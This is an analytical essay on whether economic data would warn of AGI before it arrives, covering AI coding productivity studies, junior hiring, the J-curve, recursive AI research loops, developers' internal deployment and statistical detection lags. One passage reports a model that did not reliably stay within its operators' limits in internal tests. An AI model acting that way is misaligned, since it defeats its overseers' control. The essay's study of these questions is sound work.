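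Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer grew 1.7-fold. This may be the most useful finding for anyone who treats AI revenue as an early sign of economic change, because it shows that an AI company's income from a customer can multiply while that customer's output grows modestly. This could continue, since $856 is still small next to an engineer's salary.

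He and his colleagues could not see whether customers got more out of the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. As a check, they ran the same comparison for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

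| Stage of production | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in total use of new apps, as measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to find even a small audience. They may be poor, or people may take time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry and the part where AI might save the most.

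This is the bottleneck from the earlier models, seen in an actual industry. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it, which is lower than most of the modellers assumed. In a simplified process with two equally important stages, writing code and everything after it, that elasticity means a 2.8-fold increase in code raises final output by 24%, and an unlimited increase raises it by 26%. Beyond the 2.8-fold increase, better coding tools would add almost nothing until AI also took over the reviewing, testing and selling.

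The two studies differ on why the gains have grown over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent, within weeks of its launch. Their gains levelled off, then rose sharply after a better model, Opus 4.5, came out, which suggests that progress in AI reaches programmers almost at once. In the other study, He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the same model releases, but they found an equally large effect when they tested a made-up release date in a month without a launch, so they could not separate better models from growing use. Demirer and colleagues have the cleaner comparison because their early adopters all started at about the same time. If they are right, most of the delay in software comes after the code is written.

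Other evidence suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30 million commits and found that AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised the quantity of code developers contributed by 3.6%.

Even a large productivity gain among programmers would be hard to detect in national output. The United States has roughly two million programmers. If each costs an employer $150,000 a year, their work comes to about $300 billion, or 1% of output. If they shipped 30% more, output would rise by 0.3%, or 0.1 percentage points a year over three years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its growth estimate for a single quarter by 0.9 points.

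### Jobs for the young

Employment could change before output does, since a firm can stop hiring before it has worked out how to produce more. There is little sign of this overall. Employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September 2026, much the same as in August, and job openings rose.

The best evidence of an effect concerns workers at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs with that of people the same age in less exposed ones. They control for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a fall in sales. Their first version, in August 2025, found a gap of 13%. Their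 August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts the gap at 19%.

The 19% gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10% since late 2022, employment in the exposed ones would be down about 11%, and much of that fall could come from vacancies that firms never advertised. The gap is also small relative to national employment. If 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, the gap is about half a million jobs, or 0.3% of US employment, and many of those affected will have found other work.

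Remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring. Most jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. Since the pandemic, firms may have become less willing to hire beginners whom experienced colleagues rarely meet and can't easily train. That would reduce junior hiring in the same occupations even if AI had no effect. Comparing jobs within the same firm doesn't rule this out, because the accountants may work from home while the warehouse staff do not. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the occupations that people can do remotely and still found a gap. This is good evidence against the remote-work explanation, but it relies on the exposed jobs that remain, a small and unusual group.

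Wu's 2026 study of graduates found no effect of AI. The two results may not conflict. Graduates who can't get jobs in occupations exposed to AI may take jobs in other occupations, in which case a study of how graduates fare overall would find little effect.

Other signs people cite are weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Knightley reports an unemployment rate of 9.7% for recent graduates aged 20 to 24 in July 2026, against 2.7% for all graduates, but July is when a new class starts looking for work. LinkedIn's measure of entry-level hiring for graduates has fallen 17% since 2019, but that period starts three years before ChatGPT's release. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that AI had been the leading reason given for announced job cuts for five months running, with 112,713 cuts attributed to it. Employers lay off more than ten times that number in an ordinary month,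 and they have a motive to cite AI because investors like to hear it.

Junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI has probably changed, and AI is the most likely single cause. It is much less clear whether AI accounts for most of the change.

### Investment that nobody counts

Two main accounts explain how AI could already matter a great deal while the national figures look ordinary. One is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in 2021. It offers a reason for the early dip in productivity that Barnett mentioned in his comment on Kokotajlo's essay. The national accounts record the hours that firms spend on retraining people, reorganising work and cleaning up data, but mostly miss what those hours produce, because nobody sells it.

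If a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year and five of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works, it sells 95 units with the same staff. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although nobody is less productive. If the new methods later let the same 100 people produce 110 units, measured productivity jumps, and it overstates the improvement because the statistics never counted the redesign as investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software, American productivity was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

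The J-curve makes it reasonable to expect some delay, but it can hide only so much growth. A steady amount of uncounted investment lowers the level of measured output but not its growth rate. To take a percentage point off growth every year, the hidden investment has to increase every year by about 1% of output. In the United States, this means about $300 billion extra in the first year and nearly $1 trillion a year by the third. Firms whose use of AI is mostly shallow are unlikely to be spending that much on reorganising around it, so the J-curve might well be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth but can't be hiding a boom.

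The J-curve explanation is also hard to test in real time, because a technology in the dip of its J-curve and one that will never raise productivity produce the same ordinary figures for years. Soto and colleagues looked for an early difference by grouping industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity growth appears higher in exposed industries such as information and finance, but the gap has been fairly consistent over time, so it may have little to do with AI. They say the economy is in a buildout phase and that a widening gap between the groups would be a sign of change.

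### AI as a normal technology

Delay is central to the other account. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread like electricity or the internet, with its largest effects arriving over decades. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They distinguish advances in AI methods, the products built on them, the first use of those products, and the much slower adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. AI methods can advance very fast without speeding up that adaptation.

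Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little. The gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms in risky settings such as medicine adopt slowly for good reason, since a tool that works in tests may fail in use. They also distrust counts of users. In one survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

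The software company is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it changed faster than the factories did. AI wrote almost none of its pull requests at the start of 2024 and about 90% of them by April 2026. What happened next fits their account well. Work began to queue at the review stage, people checked less, and the company had to rebuild the process around automated reviewers. The essay is persuasive on how existing organisations absorb tools that need people around them. It is less useful on AI that could do the reorganising itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as the relevant prospect.

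### What each side can claim

All these figures are consistent with the economic warning argument. Investment came first, followed by large gains in coding and then perhaps some decline in junior hiring, while productivity has not yet changed. This is roughly the order one would expect if capability were rising smoothly and AGI were some way off.

But that reading is becoming harder to defend. Suppose someone who accepts it expects 2031 to be the first year in which world output doubles. By Christiano's test, the four-year doubling then has to run from 2027 to 2030. If growth accelerates over those years, it would start at around 10% in 2027. The leading country's economy has just grown 2.2%, about a third of it from construction and computer purchases, and there is no sign in this of such a jump. Anyone who still accepts the warning argument has to date the transformation well into the 2030s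 or expect growth to rise sharply in 2027.

Critics such as Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would say that the figures will look ordinary until AGI arrives. They can point to software, where AI multiplied the lines of code by 17 with no measurable change in what people used. If a gain that large can fail to reach customers, output figures are a poor guide to how capable AI systems are. But this reading would fit almost any data short of a boom. People who think that AGI is decades away or that AI is merely useful also expect ordinary growth before AGI, so ordinary growth doesn't favor this reading over theirs.

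The software studies count against one of Yudkowsky's reasons, that regulation would hold weaker AI back, with coding the most likely exception. Regulation did not keep these developers from reaching their users. The time people needed to check the work and customers' limited demand for more apps held the gains back. A system that also did the checking would remove the first limit all at once, the kind of sudden release that Besiroglu expected.

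## 2025 to 2026: AI used inside developers before it reaches the economy

AI developers write software themselves, and they can use a new system in their own work before anyone else has it. People in the field call this internal deployment, whether or not the developer releases the system later. It is the basis of the strongest current objection to the economic warning argument. A developer uses its best systems for AI research, those systems help build better ones, and the better ones do the next round of research. If this goes fast enough, AGI arrives within a year or two, while customers are still learning to use much weaker products and national statistics look ordinary.

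The objection is that developers would reach AGI before weaker systems had spread through the economy, even if capability improved gradually and those systems would be worth a great deal to firms. Kokotajlo's 2020 scenarios included something similar, but since 2025 people have worked out the mechanism in more detail, and developers have begun to publish figures on it.

As with Davidson's model, much depends on whether bottlenecks slow AI research less than they slow the wider economy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they may, because smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently. A shortage of chips may therefore hold AI research back less than sceptics expect.

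### When research feeds on itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, suppose that a developer has AI able to do everything its researchers do, and that its stock of chips never grows. Progress must then come from software, which includes training methods, model designs and data. Better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which improve the software further, and this loop needs no new factories or customers.

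Such a loop needn't accelerate. People already use the economy's output to build machines that produce more output, yet growth stays at a few per cent a year. As Forethought explains in another article, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *r*, the return to research, be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace.

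| Return to research (*r*) | First three doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | about 500 years |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months | about 3 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3 months | under 2 years |

Eth and Davidson thought *r* was probably above 1, because AI software had improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. They considered eight months too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after the initial training, and 3.6 months too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on six months.

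They also expected a burst of rapid AI progress at the start, which the table omits. Soon after AI could do all the research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They thought AI could then become dramatically more advanced within months on the same chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, applies similar reasoning to research of every kind. AI's total research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each chip does ten times as much research as a year earlier and there are 2.5 times as many chips. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. If these rates last until AI contributes as much research as people do, their combined research effort will grow about 13-fold in the following year, and the paper forecasts that a century of technological progress would then take less than a decade.

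The same arithmetic, applied to earlier years, implies there might be little warning. AI would contribute about 4% as much as human researchers one year before matching their effort, and less than 0.2% as much two years before.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about this loop. An invented company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that can speed up the company's own research, hoping to stay ahead of its American rivals and China's leading developer. The scenario measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

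In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a system called Agent-1, and later versions of Agent-1 raise it to 2. Agent-2, which designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human engineers, raises it to 3 in January 2027. The company keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and outside OpenBrain only some American officials and Chinese spies know what it can do. By the middle of 2027 the multiplier is 10, according to a summary of the scenario, and the company has automated most of its research.

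Overall AI progress speeds up by less than these multipliers, because they apply only to algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress 25% faster, and a multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast.

The economy in *AI 2027* has visibly changed by late 2026. Share prices have risen 30% in a year, junior software engineers are struggling to find work, 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington, and OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion for the year. Observers would see a technology boom, but nothing close to a four-year doubling of world output. A few months later, the research runs mostly without people.

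That revenue figure has turned out to be a little low, since Anthropic alone booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The forecast was made in April 2025 and was fairly accurate on this point, but that doesn't confirm the rest of it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said their forecasts up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than those for 2027, which depend on how strongly AI speeds up research, because the earlier ones mostly extended existing trends. They thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story. They later said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

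### Whether computing power stops the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a developer had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting. Eth and Davidson considered this problem, along with the months it takes to train each new model. They answered that better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get shorter as the loop went on.

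Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025. They would give the loop about even odds of running away if only researchers' effort mattered. But the computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software had both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other fields of software, and they took this as a sign that progress depends heavily on experiments. Eth and Davidson may therefore be attributing to researchers some progress that came from greater computing power.

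How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which nobody has measured well. Erdil and Barnett pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and machines is about 0.7. They thought a similar value would stop the loop before software became ten times as efficient. At 0.7, the usual bottleneck formula implies that unlimited thinking with a fixed number of experiments would make research only about five times as fast, if the two start out equally important. That speed-up would still matter a good deal, but it would fade as ideas got harder to find.

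A shortage of computing power may also limit how much a developer gains from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 10,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

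There is some evidence for a weaker version of this. One group that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs simply because their employers kept buying chips. If the supply of new chips stopped, they might look for methods that make better use of existing ones. Past data can't show how well they would succeed, because the supply has never stopped.

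### The case for broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett also doubted that developers would use AI mainly for research. According to official American estimates, research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimated that public research added about the same amount, bringing the total to about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Firms spend around 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so anyone with capable AI would earn far more by selling it for ordinary work. Research is even less profitable because inventors keep only part of the benefit of their inventions.

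Their other argument concerns skills. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that an AI could do only six of them by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The rest require skills such as handling samples, using equipment and directing long studies. Epoch AI expected that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have taken over a large share of routine jobs. It expected takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", with waves of job losses across many industries before growth or science accelerated, and public opinion changing long before then.

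This is a good argument about medicine, but it is weakest for AI research, where the objection is strongest. AI researchers don't handle toxic samples, and their experiments run on the same computers as their AI. Their work is probably among the easiest kinds of research for AI to take over without learning to do much else. The average value of research across the economy also doesn't determine what a developer would do. A company racing its rivals may care more about having the best model next year than about this year's sales, and it can use its AI for both.

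Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger for the slower parts of AI research, such as deciding which questions to ask and keeping a project on course for months. An AI that could do these things could probably do many other office jobs, so AGI and the automated researcher would likely arrive close together. But firms might not have adopted the weaker systems by then.

### Who pays for the research

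Outsiders can also notice AI progress inside a developer when it raises money. A developer has to buy more chips to keep its research growing, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, finances most of what AI developers spend. Investors want to see what they are funding, so a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has to show its progress to many people, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. Data centres are also hard to hide, and local opposition killed at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

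A developer could avoid some of this scrutiny if a government paid, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a technological cold war, or if it belonged to a company with large profits from another business. Google, for example, can fund a great deal of AI research from advertising. Investors and neighbours would know that a company was building a huge data centre, but not whether the AI inside it was doing the work of ten researchers or ten thousand.

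The sums are also tiny relative to the world economy, even though they are enormous for a company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single firm can use better AI to make more money and buy more chips, which in turn improve its AI, without much effect on national output. Anthropic, for example, has grown very fast, but its revenue is still only about 0.06% of world output.

### What developers have measured

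Developers have published a good deal about this loop in 2026, but nearly all of it comes from their own measurements. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article on the report, the share had been under 5% before the first release of Claude Code, and code output per person had risen eightfold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) The studies of GitHub users found that lines of code are a poor guide to useful output, so the eightfold rise is evidence of heavy use more than of fast progress.

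Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its staff. In April 2026, the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and had to decide what counts as leading a piece of work, so the rise is more informative than either figure. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass half in early 2027, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

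Anthropic also reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The 26% figure helps explain why. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would be done only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger, but people still have to check the results and wait for experiments.

This finding is evidence against a runaway loop in 2026. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has fallen behind the *AI 2027* schedule, in which the multiplier reaches 2 around the end of the year. That multiplier covers only algorithms, so overall progress would be just one and a half times as fast. If Anthropic was measuring overall progress, it would have found no doubling even if it were exactly on schedule.

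OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

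The median OpenAI researcher used almost no AI in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about the salary of an ordinary programmer. By comparison, the software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month on each developer in April. Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI is evidently willing to give up scarce chips for this, which is better evidence of usefulness than a survey of its staff.

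### Cunningham's estimate of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the developers added no more people or chips. In their model it does if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

return to research × rise in capability from better algorithms × rise in research effort from better capability.

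The calculation measures capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It sets the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the product of the return, the points gained, and the proportional rise in research effort per point to reach 1, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

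Their evidence on the actual figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That gain is about 9% a point, short of the 15% needed, and the true figure is probably lower because people tend to overestimate such gains. To reach 15% at every point, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

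This is the best public estimate of the loop, and it supports the view that the economy still has time to show a warning, but it is fragile in at least two ways. First, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose steeply. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. Second, the return to research is uncertain. Some estimates put the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

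Other corrections have the opposite effect. Research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold since OpenAI and others began using AI so heavily, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. Engineers' productivity also accounts for only part of research effort, since much of the cost is computing.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They want developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and how many technical advances come from AI. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly without these figures.

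Earlier forecasts were similarly cautious. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the computing power effectively available for training would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among expert forecasters.

The loop might also speed up only some AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding, mathematics and the tuning of AI systems. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these areas in the near term than across all capabilities. Economic output could then stay on trend while AI research sped up.

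But a system that is brilliant at tuning algorithms and ordinary at everything else isn't AGI. The objection succeeds only if narrow progress quickly leads to broad progress. This could happen if narrow systems discovered a method that lets AI learn new jobs from a few examples. AI would then become broadly capable all at once, and the economy would have little time to adjust. Without such a discovery, developers would have to gather data and experience from one line of work after another, mostly by selling to customers in it, and the economy would visibly change along the way.

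### Systems that developers held back

In several cases in 2026, a developer had abilities in-house that the public couldn't buy. How long these abilities stayed unknown matters for the objection, because a widely known system is not a surprise even if the public can't use it.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. METR tested an early version in March, and Anthropic published a long account of the model's abilities in April. In May, METR reported that the model could complete about half of tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. At least one outside group therefore knew about the model before it was announced, and the public could read about it within weeks of METR's test. Outsiders also learned how much Anthropic's own researchers thought it helped them.

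OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a similar process. Willison guesses that the late-July jump in OpenAI's use of AI marks when staff got the model. If he is right, they had it for about two weeks before OpenAI warned the public that it might have reached "critical", the top level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. Reuters reported the warning on 7 August. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before the release and published results later in September.

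Mathematics is an odder case. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, from a model it had not released. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders therefore learned of the model's ability about as soon as OpenAI had a result it wanted to show, although the model stayed inside the company.

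Hardly any of this could appear in economic statistics. Even if each manuscript had saved a mathematician a year's work at $150,000, the total would be about $108 million, or 0.0003% of American output, and OpenAI gave the papers away. Of these cases, the mathematics comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because ability rose greatly with almost no effect on output, though it wasn't a secret.

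Some disclosures were involuntary. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests.

Developers have good reasons to disclose what their AI can do. They want to attract customers, investors and staff, and they have promised governments and the public to report dangerous abilities. Employees also leak information, and outside testers publish their findings. This makes it less likely that a company could build something close to AGI without the public knowing.

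The disclosed cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nobody can list the systems that developers successfully hid. The companies also chose most of what they disclosed and when. They announced a mathematical result that made them look good and published automation figures using their own definitions. A developer worried about regulators or about helping its rivals could publish less next year without breaking any promise.

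The delays would also matter more if the loop took hold. OpenAI's staff probably got Astra six weeks before its release, and at the present pace a model doesn't change much in six weeks. At a multiplier of 10, with overall progress 5.5 times as fast, the same six weeks would contain about eight months of progress at today's pace. Companies as open as they are now would then be describing systems they had already replaced.

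## 2026: how much warning economic signs would give

Official statistics lag events even more than developers' announcements do, and a change in them has to stand out from ordinary ups and downs before anyone can act on it.

### How late the official figures are

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second after 60 days and a third after 90. It then revises its figures every autumn, and more thoroughly about every five years. If AI began to raise growth on 1 January, the first official output figure to include the effect would appear at the end of April.

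The earliest estimates of economic growth are provisional because they rest on partial data, and statisticians fill the gaps by projecting past trends (BEA, 2024). This works well while those trends continue. If growth sped up for a new reason, the projections would probably be too low, so the first estimate would understate the change.

Early corrections to quarterly growth estimates are fairly small: BEA (2026) found that the first and third estimates differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, and that the gap has been shrinking. Later corrections are larger. BEA (2023) found an average difference of 1.2 points between the first estimate and the latest one, and that early estimates correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time. Knightley estimates that AI investment contributed about 0.7 points to US growth over the past year.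 In a single quarter, an effect of that size would be smaller than the average 1.2-point correction, although corrections to different quarters partly cancel out over a year.

The second estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.9 points higher than the first. Judging by the spread of past revisions in BEA (2021), about one in six second estimates should change by at least that much. A separate measure that adds up incomes instead of spending grew 4.4% in that quarter, which supports the upward revision. The Rio Times gives 23 December as the date of the third estimate.

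Forecasters try to shorten the wait with "nowcasts", which estimate the current quarter's output from monthly data. *Upward Revision in GDP* (Chinn, 2026) shows a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta nowcast that estimated, five weeks before the fourth quarter ended, that growth was slowing to 2.9%. But nowcasts rely on how monthly figures have moved with output in the past, and AI might change that relationship.

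Jobs figures arrive sooner, usually within about a week of the end of the month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises them twice over the next two months and then checks them once a year against tax records. In September 2025 it announced that its count for March 2025 was probably about 900,000 jobs too high. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers is smaller than that, at roughly half a million jobs.

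### Telling a boom from noise

Perfectly accurate figures would still leave room for doubt, because quarterly growth jumps about for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Let *s* be the standard deviation of quarterly growth, which is roughly its typical distance from the average. Suppose growth rises by *d* percentage points and stays there. The average of *n* quarters has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, and statisticians usually want to see a rise of about two standard errors before they believe it. The rise therefore stands out once *d* = 2*s*/√*n*, or

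*n* = (2*s*/*d*)².

According to an older BEA note, annualised quarterly growth ranged from −3.2% to 9.8% between 1983 and 2000. If growth follows a bell curve, a range that wide over 72 quarters implies a standard deviation (*s*) of about 2.7 points. Calmer periods give lower values, so the table also uses an assumed 2.2.

The last column uses the lower value of *s* and shows how much a measure that doubles every four months would grow in the meantime. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly that doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

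| Lasting rise in growth | Quarters needed, *s* = 2.2 | Quarters needed, *s* = 2.7 | Growth of the capability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 | 29 | about 20,000-fold |
| 2 points | 5 | 7 | 13-fold |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 | 2.8-fold |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 1.7-fold |

A one-point rise would be a huge achievement for any technology, and confirming it would take nearly five years. AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. If they kept improving at the same pace over that period, they would be able to complete tasks that take a person 160 years. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but many people expect AGI well within five years.

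The table is also optimistic because it assumes that statisticians know the old average exactly, that growth in one quarter is unrelated to growth in the next, and that nobody revises the data. Even then, the chance of detecting the rise after *n* quarters is about 50%, since luck is as likely to push the measured average below the detection threshold as above it. Raising that chance to about 84% requires replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3, which gives 44 quarters for a one-point rise and 5 for a three-point rise.

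However, a takeoff would raise growth over several years rather than in a single step. In the earlier illustration, AI revenue quadruples every year from 0.1% of world output. If all of it is extra output, it adds about one percentage point to growth in the second year, five in the third and 19 in the fourth. With American levels of noise (*s* = 2.2), this acceleration would have an even chance of standing out about halfway through the third year, when AI revenue would already be about 3% of world output. The data would take at least another month to publish, leaving about five months before the fourth year, in which the world economy grows by a fifth.

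Noise in output data hides small effects of AI for years, but it would hide a real boom for only a few months. Most of the delay in detecting AI's effect comes from waiting for it to become large. An early effect would therefore be hard to spot in output, but a late and very clear warning is still possible.

### Faster sources

Company accounts are no quicker than the official figures. American listed companies usually publish them within about six weeks of the end of a quarter, by which time BEA's first estimate is out. But they give a much stronger signal. Revenue that quadruples in a year grows 41% in a quarter, so an error of a few per cent would not hide that growth. Anthropic's accounts should also become more regular, since it listed on the Nasdaq in November, while OpenAI is still private.

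Chip sales data come out sooner. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, publishes each month's revenue by about the tenth of the next month. South Korea, which makes much of the world's memory chips, publishes its chip exports for the first 20 days of each month almost immediately afterward. Both series include chips for phones and cars, and reflect prices as well as quantities.

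Usage data could be the fastest sign of all, since a developer can see every day what its customers ask for. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, which sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by type of work. The reports can show AI spreading from coding into accounting long before accountants' output changes. But they cover one company's customers, appear only every few months, and depend on what Anthropic chooses to release. They also measure how much people use AI, not how much more they produce, and in software the two turned out to be very different.

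### The signposts compared

| Signpost | How early it would move | What else could move it | How it could miss AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Late, once AI is a few per cent of the economy | Wars, tariffs, defence spending, revised prices | A developer reaches AGI while customers are still adopting weaker systems |
| Productivity | About when output does, perhaps after a dip | Recessions, changes in hours worked, revised prices | Firms are still reorganising, or extra work piles up at the review stage |
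| Jobs | Possibly before output, starting with junior hiring | Interest rates, remote work, the business cycle | AI speeds up research without replacing many workers elsewhere |
| Revenue | Years before output | Price cuts, developers buying from one another, customers experimenting | A developer keeps its best system for its own use |
| Investment | Before most of the revenue | Cheap credit, speculation | Better algorithms bring AGI on existing chips, or a crash hides continuing progress |
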